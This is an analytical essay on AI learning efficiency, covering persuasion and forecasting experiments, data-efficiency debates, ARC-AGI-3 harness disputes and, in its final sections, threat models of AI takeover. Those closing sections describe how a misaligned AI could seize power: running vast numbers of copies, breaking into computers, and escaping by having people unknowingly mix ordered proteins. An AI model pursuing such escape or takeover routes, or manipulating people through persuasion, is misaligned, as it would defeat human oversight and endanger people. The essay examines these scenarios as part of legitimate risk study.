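On a podcast from the digital-rights group EFF, Narayanan said that no magic piece of text will persuade you of something you never wanted to believe. A reader of AI Snake Oil, his newsletter with Kapoor, added that people who meet resistance to their goals analyse it and adapt, so their responses to a persuader keep changing. By contrast, *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that events have already falsified the predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will.

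Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since tested the persuasion claim in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI system that argued for it. These conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

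The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and found the best amateurs through a tournament with 1,154 entrants.

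| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best amateurs from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance. The last row compares them with the AI systems in the same experiment, which did a little better than the AI average across all three experiments. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

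The AI lost its whole advantage when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, written at human speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points, and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone predicted the effect less well, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones.

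So the AI systems seem to have won mainly through speed, rather than by learning more from each piece of evidence, such as a participant's replies. Earlier research summarised in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points the same way. Large experiments found that facts mattered more than tailoring the message to the person, although at least one study found a clear benefit from tailoring. Nothing in these experiments needed the kind of insight that the humans in Yudkowsky's story gain into alien psychology. Those humans study it for thirty alien minutes, which for them is more than three million years, before they talk their way onto the aliens' internet.

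The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

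Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

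The experiments don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, because agreeing with a policy or giving away part of a small bonus isn't really acting against one's own interests. Narayanan may also be right that there is no magic text. But the broader claim that people are already near the limit of persuasion looks wrong for written conversations between strangers. People may still be near the limit of what anyone can do with 50 words every minute and a half, since the best of them matched the AI under those conditions. The experiments don't cover speech or persuaders whom the audience already trusts. The software also stopped people from pasting in prepared text, which probably slowed them somewhat.

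### Whether people are near the ceiling in forecasting

AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters more recently, and it is less clear that they have passed them. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters beat AI systems in each of four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The AI systems trailed by 11 points in the first quarter and 20 in the last, though the margins of error overlap. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best AI model in its sample and 0.081 for superforecasters. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute expected them to match superforecasters' scores in late 2026. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still projected that AI would not overtake its professional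 forecasters until mid-2027.

An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, after hundreds of entrants had predicted a wide variety of events over the summer. The Hindustan Times reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Three places in the top five are harder to attribute to luck than a single win would be, unless a large share of the entrants were bots.

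Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. He attributes the bots' success mostly to speed and capacity, as in the persuasion experiments. A bot can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies where a person has to rely on judgement. One bot read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer a single question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a system that split a question about the common cold among three helper programs, read 16 websites in two minutes and answered after five. This resembles Sotala's suggestion that AI could follow several lines of research at once and combine the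 results.

The other main evidence comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continually updated test. In July 2026 the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the test compares improving machines with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair.

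For some questions, ForecastBench gives every forecaster the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that by August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than that price. After a correction for the number of tests, none had done better, including the superforecasters' median. Market prices may already be nearly as accurate as forecasts can be, as Narayanan and Kapoor might expect, or there may be too few questions to reveal a small advantage. It is only weak evidence of such an advantage that one developer of a forecasting AI reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months, because a few traders in a large market will always win large sums by luck.

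Their forecasting claim has therefore held up better than the one about persuasion. AI systems forecast as well as the best individuals, but nobody has shown that they clearly outperform a team of trained people with simple software. If people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI scores should level off soon. But the bots still have faults that their developers can probably fix, such as failing to read some web pages, which suggests that their scores can still rise.

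Most of these questions are only about whether something will happen. A planner needs to know what would happen if it took a particular action, and AI systems seem to be weaker at predicting that. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse on questions like "if A happens, how likely is B?" than on ordinary ones. The experts its author consulted thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions and expected it to improve gradually.

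## How efficiently today's AI systems learn

The AI systems that now rival superforecasters have read far more text than any superforecaster could, so their skill doesn't show that they learn efficiently. To place them between people and the ideal reasoner, we need to know how much evidence they need to reach that skill. That depends on the kind of learning, because a language model learns in two quite different ways.

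The first is training, which adjusts a language model's parameters, the huge set of numbers it contains. A computer repeatedly shows the model some text and changes the parameters so that the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) a little better. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which they give the model problems with checkable answers and adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

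The second is in-context learning, which happens while someone is using the model. The parameters stay fixed, but the model's answers depend on everything in the current session. A good model can often use an invented notation correctly after one example. The model loses what it learned when the session ends, unless someone saves it.

In Bayesian terms, training gives a system something like a prior, which it updates on evidence from the session. The comparison is loose, but it explains why people can disagree completely about how well the same system learns.

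### A million times more text than a person

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that today's models learn vastly less efficiently than people. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times as many as an adult has heard and read, and 200 trillion is a million times as many.

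He finds the same pattern outside language. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and most people can learn to steer a robot arm by remote control within hours. Robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work. AI companies also hire hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same textbook exercise hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do it once or twice.

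Patel concludes that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and may not have become much better at learning from it. As evidence, he points out that freely downloadable models trail the best private ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect a model's answers and train on them, but they can copy its developer's private training methods less easily. This evidence is suggestive at best, since competitors could also have worked out similar methods themselves.

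Patel argues that billions of years of evolution can't explain the difference by having stored the equivalent of a trained model in our DNA, because the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. The genome is actually closer to 0.75 gigabytes, since it has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, which helps his case. He thinks evolution more likely found a good way of learning, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime. He adds that even after training that should have made up for evolution, a model still seems to need something like a hundred professors to pick up a new programming language, while an educated person doesn't.

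### How much of the gap comes from unfair comparisons

A June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong argues that most of the gap disappears once people's earlier learning is counted. On this view, it is unfair to compare someone who learns to drive in 30 hours with a program that starts from nothing, because the person has already spent about two decades learning how objects move, what other people are likely to do and what a road is for.

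The post's main evidence that preparation matters is an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who took a simple video game with platforms, ladders, monsters and a key, and removed the clues that people normally rely on. In one version, plain blocks replaced the recognisable objects. In others, the background hid which surfaces a player could stand on, objects with the same function looked different, or the game was rotated so that gravity seemed to pull sideways. Most of these changes slowed people down substantially. When the researchers hid the main visual clues about objects all at once, the time people needed rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves.

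The researchers also tested a learning program on a smaller, related game. Hiding what the objects were, or which surfaces the program could use, made almost no difference because it had never used those clues. But it slowed down when objects with the same function no longer looked alike.

So people learn a new game efficiently in large part because of what they already know. But the experiment doesn't show that people and programs would learn equally well with equal preparation. Even in the hardest version, people kept their basic sense of space and their expectation that objects persist. They had also learned most of what they knew from a childhood's worth of data, which leaves open how they got such useful knowledge from so little data.

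The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar objection in the comments. He argues that no known general-purpose learning program would drive like a person after the equivalent of 18 years of books, videos and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of driving lessons. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it already, since that would have been far easier than what the self-driving companies Waymo and Tesla have done.

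The post's author partly agrees, but also blames the computers inside the cars. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters if each is stored very compactly. The human brain has about 150 trillion connections between neurons. The author gives a 60 percent chance that existing methods, on a much larger scale and with about two years of varied driving experience, could produce a program that drives as well as a person. This is a personal guess, since nobody has tried it. The program would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer.

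### What blind and deafblind people show

Patel's ratio of up to a million counts only words, but children also see, hear and touch things all day. The post estimates how much information reaches a child through the eyes by the age of 12. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 binary digits a second. The two eyes see mostly the same things, so the second adds only about 20 percent. Over 200 million waking seconds, this gives

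10^6 × 10 × 1.2 × 2 × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^15 binary digits

A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of real information each, contains about 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this count, the child has received about 15 times as much data as the model.

Byrnes replies that people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent as anyone else, except in tasks that directly need the missing sense. He thinks vision makes up more than 99 percent of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5 percent. If people can lose nearly all of this data and still become just as clever, its quantity can't explain human intelligence. He adds that a fair count would include the images used to train AI systems. Patel makes the same argument about blind and deaf people, and says that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That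 last claim is doubtful for people who grow up among fluent signers, because signing is language too.

This is strong evidence that vision isn't essential, but it doesn't restore the ratio of a million. If we take Byrnes's percentages at face value, a deafblind child still receives up to about 1.2 × 10^13 bits through touch and the other senses, about a thirteenth of the text in the training set. Much of that is repetitive, such as the feeling of the same chair for an hour, but so is much of what sighted children see. A child could learn through touch alone that objects are solid, stay where they are put and fall when dropped. Depending on what we count as data, the ratio can therefore favour the model, or favour the child by as much as a million, and nobody has a good way to count only the useful part.

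### Learning more from each example

Another reason for the gap is that developers have had little incentive to close it. Text has been plentiful, so it has usually been cheaper to train a model on new text than to make it learn more from old text. According to the LessWrong post, training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to write new documents on the same themes as existing ones, then added its output to the training data. This gave up to about 60 percent of the improvement from having 20 times as much original text.

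The most striking results come from EfficientZero, a series of game-playing programs. They learn to predict what will happen in a game after each possible action, then use these predictions to simulate different actions before choosing one. They also relearn from recordings of their earlier play, using what they have learned since.

The newest version the post discusses, EfficientZero V2 (2024), played 26 old Atari games with only about two hours of practice on each. Researchers rescaled the scores so that random play earns 0 and a human tester earns 1. The program's average was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. A few very high scores raise the average, and the program beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games. In the detective game Private Eye, it scored 100 points, against almost 70,000 for the human. People also beat every comparable program on eight other games, mostly ones that require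 patient exploration with few rewards. Prior knowledge, such as what keys and doors are for, helps most in these games.

Byrnes doesn't think such programs are as efficient as they look. He says AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if someone showed that it needed only 100 games to learn the rules and could have played the rest in its head, he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. People have little time for this kind of practice, because they aren't paying attention to today's events while they replay yesterday's.

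Byrnes is right that imagined practice uses resources, but it uses computing power rather than evidence. A program that learns a game from two hours of real play needs little evidence, however much imagined practice it does in between. A more serious limitation is that the method needs an accurate internal model of the world. Nobody has yet built one broad enough to train a language model across all the subjects it covers.

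### Whether larger models would close the gap

Larger models learn more from the same text, and the brain is larger than any current model. The LessWrong post compares the brain's 150 trillion connections with the 10 trillion parameters that Anthropic's Claude Mythos is rumoured to have, a ratio of 15. Patel responds that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about ten, which he calculates from a well-known study of how models improve with size and data.

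The study, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 and which people call the Chinchilla paper, trained hundreds of models and fitted this formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, the average penalty for poor predictions of the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, and A and B are constants.

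Training costs are roughly proportional to N × D. A developer can therefore increase N by 1 percent and reduce D by 1 percent at about the same cost. Call the parameter term P and the data term Q. The change lowers P by 0.34 percent and raises Q by 0.28 percent. If the developer has already found the best split, the two effects must cancel:

0.34 × P = 0.28 × Q, so P = 0.82 × Q

Above the minimum E, the loss is then P + Q = 1.82 × Q. An infinite number of parameters makes P zero, so the data term can grow to 1.82 × Q without making the total any worse. Because the data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, the amount of data can fall by a factor of

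1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

So Patel's "about ten" is right. Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected the study's exponents to about 0.35 and 0.37, which gives a factor of about 7. With the original exponents, a model with 15 times as many parameters, to match the brain, would save only a factor of about 4. None of these factors is close to 50,000, let alone a million.

The factor of 8.5 assumes the best split between model size and data. Developers often choose a smaller model on purpose, because it is cheaper to run, and train it on far more text than would be best for its size. If they use 100 times as much, the parameter term is about three times the data term, and infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 140. Most of that larger reduction only removes the extra data that developers added to make up for the model's small size.

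If the formula holds far outside the range of sizes that the researchers tested, the same kind of model, trained in the same way, could not learn from as little text as a person does, however large it was. A better training method could still change the formula's constants or exponents, and the experiments with repeated and rewritten text show that some improvement is possible without a new kind of model.

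The formula also assumes that the learners being compared have the same loss, and people never reach a modern model's loss. Even models from 2022 predict the next token better than people do, according to the LessWrong post. A person who has seen 200 million tokens can reason and hold a conversation but would do badly at guessing the next word of a random web page. Models therefore need some of the extra text for an ability that people don't have, and we can't use the formula to work out how much of it they need for the abilities we care about.

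Byrnes thinks the brain uses a much better method, and expects that human-level AI will eventually need only one gaming graphics card. His forecast of a sudden takeoff rests on this view. According to the LessWrong post, most further savings in data will probably require more computing. The scaling formula can't show which view is right, because it describes only the method developers already use.

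### Learning an unfamiliar game

All of this concerns learning during training, whereas ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a system learns within a session. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, can take a few kinds of action, and has to discover what the objects are, how they behave and what counts as winning.

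The scoring rewards players who learn from few actions. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 20, the AI scores 25 percent, and if it needs 100 it scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, because only actions that change the game are counted, so the test comes close to separating learning efficiency from thinking speed.

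A score can be hard to interpret, though. A system would score 63 percent if it solved every level with 26 percent more actions than the human baseline, or if it matched the baseline on levels worth 63 percent of the total and failed all the others.

| Date in 2026 | System | Software around the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best system at launch | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Standard | 7.8% |
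| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

*Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports the July record, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reports the two September scores. The scores are for games that ARC Prize does not publish.

The two Astra scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. The dispute began in July, when OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning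 and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses designed to beat the test but considers general settings that any customer can use fair if the developer reports them. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

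When Astra came out, many reports compared its score of 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that only Astra's score used OpenAI's memory features, so the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent without them and Sol's 7.8 percent. It adds that with the memory features, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

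The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, but the higher score seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players didn't forget their reasoning after every move. With the memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It learns more efficiently than a typical person on this narrow measure.

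However, a typical person is a much lower standard than the best people. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public without regard to their skill at puzzles, and describes its baseline as the median number of actions among players who completed a level. In March, The Decoder instead described the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, a stricter standard but still well below expert level. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score only 48 percent. An intermediate learner has to beat the best humans, and these scores don't show that Astra does.

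Training may also have prepared the newer models for this kind of game. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports smaller gains on Witness, a researcher's private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of one Witness game before its first move, because the game used common mechanics. It did worse than the previous Opus model on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The researcher thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. Astra came out even later, so its training may also have prepared it for these games.

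If that is what happened, the models learned quickly because they already knew a lot about games, like the people in Dubey's experiment. They still learned within the session, but that ability may not carry over to problems unlike anything in their training data. ARC Prize says that Astra's result isn't proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

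The procedure a model follows can matter as much as the model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. They reported scoring 99 percent on the public games with models older than Astra. ARC Prize hasn't verified this score, and the researchers replayed low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. Still, a model with fixed parameters apparently needs far fewer actions when it has to test its theories carefully.

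### Comparing language models with Bayes' theorem

Nobody knows exactly what an ideal reasoner would conclude after each move in a game. In simpler tasks, researchers can compare an AI's conclusions directly with the answer Bayes' theorem gives, as the card experiments do for people.

Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed language models flips of a biased coin and measured the probability they gave to heads on the next flip. The models often started with a poor prior, and telling them about the coin's bias corrected that prior less than showing them flips did. But as the models saw more flips, they updated their probabilities broadly as Bayes' theorem requires. Most of the remaining error came from the poor prior rather than the updates.

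*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) found much worse updating. The researchers had models recommend flights to a simulated customer over five rounds. In each round the customer chose one of three flights, which gave evidence of how much they cared about price, duration and number of stops. A Bayesian program's recommendations kept improving, while most models improved little after the first round. Models then trained to imitate the Bayesian program's predictions got better at recommending flights and at related tasks, such as recommending hotels.

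Both experiments used models that are now old, so their exact scores are weak evidence about Astra or Opus 5. The difference between the tasks is more informative. In the coin task, the evidence is just a count of heads and tails, while in the flight task the model has to work out which preferences would explain each choice. The flight task is closer to science, and the models wasted most of their evidence on it. But modest training fixed much of the problem, so developers may be able to correct a model's failure to update well in one field soon after they notice it.

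### Whether one scale can describe these systems

Astra needed about half as many actions as a typical person to learn a new puzzle game, but its training probably used many thousands of times more text than a person sees in a lifetime. A single point on a scale from human to ideal learning can't represent both facts, and a doctor couldn't use an average of the two to predict whether a model could learn to recognise a new disease from ten patients.

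A trained system can need less new evidence than the best people to learn a task in one field and more in another, depending on what its training covered, what its harness lets it remember and whether it can practise in situations it simulates itself. The resources used in training matter less once training is over, because a developer spends them once and, as Patel points out, can then spread them over billions of sessions. None of the tests so far compares a trained system with the best human learners across many unfamiliar fields, so nobody has shown that any current system is an intermediate learner in general.

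## The argument that a learner far short of the ideal could already be dangerous

Nobody has yet built a system that clearly learns better than the best people in general, but suppose that someone does. By the standard of the ideal Bayesian reasoner, it would still waste most of its evidence. The argument that it could be dangerous anyway has five premises:

1. A system's danger depends on its lead over people, and its distance from the ideal reasoner doesn't matter.
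2. Even a modest lead becomes a large one when a system thinks quickly, runs as many copies and passes on what each copy learns.
3. The system can act on the world.
4. Its goals conflict with ours.
5. People could not correct it in time.

No single writer states the argument quite like this, and most defend only some of its premises. In a well-known related paper, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith splits the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six claims, each of which assumes the earlier ones. Multiplying their probabilities gives the probability that all six are true. The same calculation applies to the five premises above, so someone can find each one fairly plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each premise is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or 33 percent. At 95 percent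 each it is 77 percent, and at 50 percent each it is 3 percent.

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues that many paths lead to disaster and few lead to a good outcome, so survival, rather than disaster, requires many things to go right. The multiplication still applies, but if a premise could be true in several independent ways, its probability should be high to begin with. It would be a mistake to give each premise 50 percent just because the future is uncertain.

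### Why the humans win in "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's story is a vivid illustration of the argument, but it doesn't isolate the effect of learning well. In *That Alien Message*, three alien days last half a billion years for the humans, so the humans think faster by a factor of

(5 × 10^8 × 365) / 3 ≈ 6 × 10^10

or about 60 billion. They get some 1,900 years for every alien second. A crew of nine runs the Earth while almost everyone else is frozen, but nine people over half a billion years still do 4.5 billion person-years of thinking. About 550 billion aliens would have to work without sleep to match that in three days. In the persuasion experiments, by comparison, the AI systems wrote roughly 500 times as fast as the debaters. That was enough to win, but it is about 100 million times smaller than the humans' advantage in the story.

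Judging by the story's own figures, speed alone might have been enough. The narrator guesses that even the aliens could work out the science needed for a technological civilisation in perhaps tens of millennia. Minds no cleverer than the aliens could do that thousands of times over in half a billion years. Without the speed, but with the same skill at using evidence, the humans would have three days to learn the aliens' psychology, physics and biology. In the story, solving the equivalent of protein folding alone takes them about a century. Even when Yudkowsky says that human civilisation would think of general relativity after a few frames of a falling apple, he allows ten years of study per frame.

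The humans also cooperate perfectly. The nine are clones, chosen because they are known to work well together, and computer safeguards supervise them. A hundred million people serve in the crew before the escape plan begins, and none warns the aliens or starts a rival plan. The aliens have no second simulated civilisation on their side. Yudkowsky ends by crediting the victory to being smarter and thinking faster, which is fair, but a learner only somewhat smarter would be in a very different position.

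### How far ahead of people a system would have to be

A chess program can beat every living person without playing perfectly. A hostile AI system would also face opponents who are far from ideal, so the premise that danger depends on its lead over people seems mostly right. But its opponents would include people with AI systems of their own, so the lead that determines the danger could be much smaller than its lead over people without such help.

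The limits on inference also remain. titotal gives the example of guessing someone's password on the first try from a log of their chats. If the log contains too little information, the system fails no matter how much better than humans it learns.

Writers disagree about how large the lead would have to be. The lowest proposed threshold is in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which argues that AI systems could conceivably lead to human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. A system that was excellent at one branch of biology and useless at everything else might be enough if someone misused it. But the paper argues only that this is conceivable, and it includes any extinction in which AI plays a significant part, whether or not the AI has goals of its own.

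Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in a 2022 post that systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a critique of the post, summarises his scenario as starting with human-level AI that arrives by 2036, is useful in a broad range of jobs and spreads quickly. No single system in this scenario has to be smarter than a capable person.

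Carlsmith sets a higher threshold. The systems he describes outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring a lot of power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they would gain by having power over people. In the persuasion experiments, AI systems beat the best available humans, but only in short written chats, and that ability alone gives a system very little power.

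Bensinger's threshold is "STEM-level AGI", where STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. His examples of what it takes include matching smart humans across all the work scientists do in a hard science, and reliably performing open-heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating theatre. This is a human level of ability, but he expects such systems to overtake people immediately or very soon, and most of the danger he describes comes after that.

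*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a more formal argument. It assumes that the system is at least as good as people at coming up with hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment, but not that it comes anywhere near the ideal reasoner.

In the second item of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that any system with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" and some way of influencing events could easily make itself overwhelmingly powerful without relying on human infrastructure. This is hard to test, because if a system failed, he could reply that its powers weren't high enough. His third item is more helpful because it lists abilities that would count as dangerous, including designing self-copying molecular machines, breaking into enough computers to build something smarter than the system itself, and understanding people well enough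 to handle them like machinery.

| Source | Ability the system needs | Main reason for the danger |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* | Possibly below human level | Powerful abilities in a few fields |
| Karnofsky | About human level | Huge numbers of copies |
| Cohen and colleagues | At least human-level hypotheses, and the ability to beat people in a conflict | Incentive to control its own reward |
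| *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* | Human level across a hard science | Rapid progress beyond people |
| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | Better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power | Planning and an understanding of power |
| *AGI Ruin* | Enough to design molecular machines or build a smarter system | Technology that people can't match |

Nobody in the table measures the danger by distance from the ideal reasoner, which fits the first premise, but nobody measures it by learning efficiency either. A system that needed a million times more text than a person could still cross any of these thresholds if its developer had the text. So a catastrophe of this kind doesn't require an intermediate learner, and a brilliant learner that knew very little would be harmless until it had learned more.

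The thresholds are also hard to apply to real systems because their skills are so uneven. *The Problem*, an overview of MIRI's case, recommends giving up the idea of "human-level" AI for this reason. It predicts that weak systems will be worse than people at some things and better at others, and that strong systems will be well outside the human range.

### What speed, copies and shared knowledge add

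Bensinger gives several reasons why a scientific AI system would surpass people. Evolution never selected the human brain for science. People can barely multiply two longish numbers in their heads, while a machine could in principle hold thousands of mathematical structures in memory at once. A machine can also run on more hardware. He points out that any one of these could be enough. If three independent advantages each had a 30 percent chance of putting the system far ahead, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66 percent.

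Karnofsky's argument is based on how many copies of a model a developer could run. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so once training is over, the same computers can run a very large number of them. Using an older forecast of how much computing human-level AI would take, he estimates that they could run several hundred million copies for a year.

We can check this roughly. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two. The computation used to train a model on 40 trillion tokens could therefore process 120 trillion tokens afterwards, whatever the model's size. If each AI worker processes 5 million tokens a year, or about 2,000 words per working hour, that is enough to run 24 million workers for a year. If each needs 300 million tokens a year because it reasons at length before acting,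 the number falls to 400,000. Both numbers are well below Karnofsky's, but 400,000 tireless experts would still be a formidable organisation.

So a limit on how clever a single system can be might not reduce the danger much. Even if no AI system could ever be much more brilliant than John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the 20th century, a world with 400,000 von Neumanns working for the same side would still be very different from ours.

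Copies of a model are less useful than different people, though, because they share the same blind spots. If each of 1,000 independent researchers has a 0.1 percent chance of finding the right idea, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. With 10,000 researchers, it is almost certain. But if there is a 50 percent chance that the model can't come up with the idea at all, no number of copies will raise the chance of success above 50 percent. This matters most in science, where the hard part is often inventing the hypothesis.

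Sharing knowledge also takes time, because copies can't learn directly from one another's sessions and have to leave notes. If 1,000 copies each write a report every day, each copy has 999 reports to read the next morning. The copies can summarise the reports or let a few copies act as managers, as human organisations do, but then most copies won't know most of what the others have learned. Developers could instead train the next version of the model on all the reports, but that takes longer.

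*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, written by a non-specialist, raises similar doubts about Karnofsky's numbers. Nobody knows how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who appear within about a year, and they may be useful only in industries that can absorb many computer-based workers. It still describes a takeover as plausible, and says this doesn't depend on there being so many copies.

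Thinking faster also shortens only the time spent thinking. Suppose a research project takes people ten years, eight spent thinking and two waiting for experiments. A system that thinks a thousand times as fast would finish in two years and three days, only five times as fast as people. Thinking a million times as fast would save less than three more days.

A system that needs fewer experiments can save much more time than one that only thinks faster. If people need 1,000 week-long experiments in a row to develop something, the work takes them 19 years. A learner that needs only 100 finishes in about two years, while one that needs all 1,000 still takes 19 years, however fast it thinks. This is probably the strongest argument for worrying about learning efficiency in particular. Efficiency matters most where evidence is slow or expensive to collect, which is also where thinking faster and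 running more copies help least.

### Whether the system could act on the world

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's example of how a system might escape its dependence on people resembles the end of his story. In the example, someone unknowingly mixes proteins that the system ordered, and they form tiny machines. He recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that they stopped raising this objection after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it.

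AlphaFold is a good reason not to be too confident about what a machine can't calculate. But it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that people had worked out by experiment, and predicting a protein's shape is a long way from designing a factory made of proteins.

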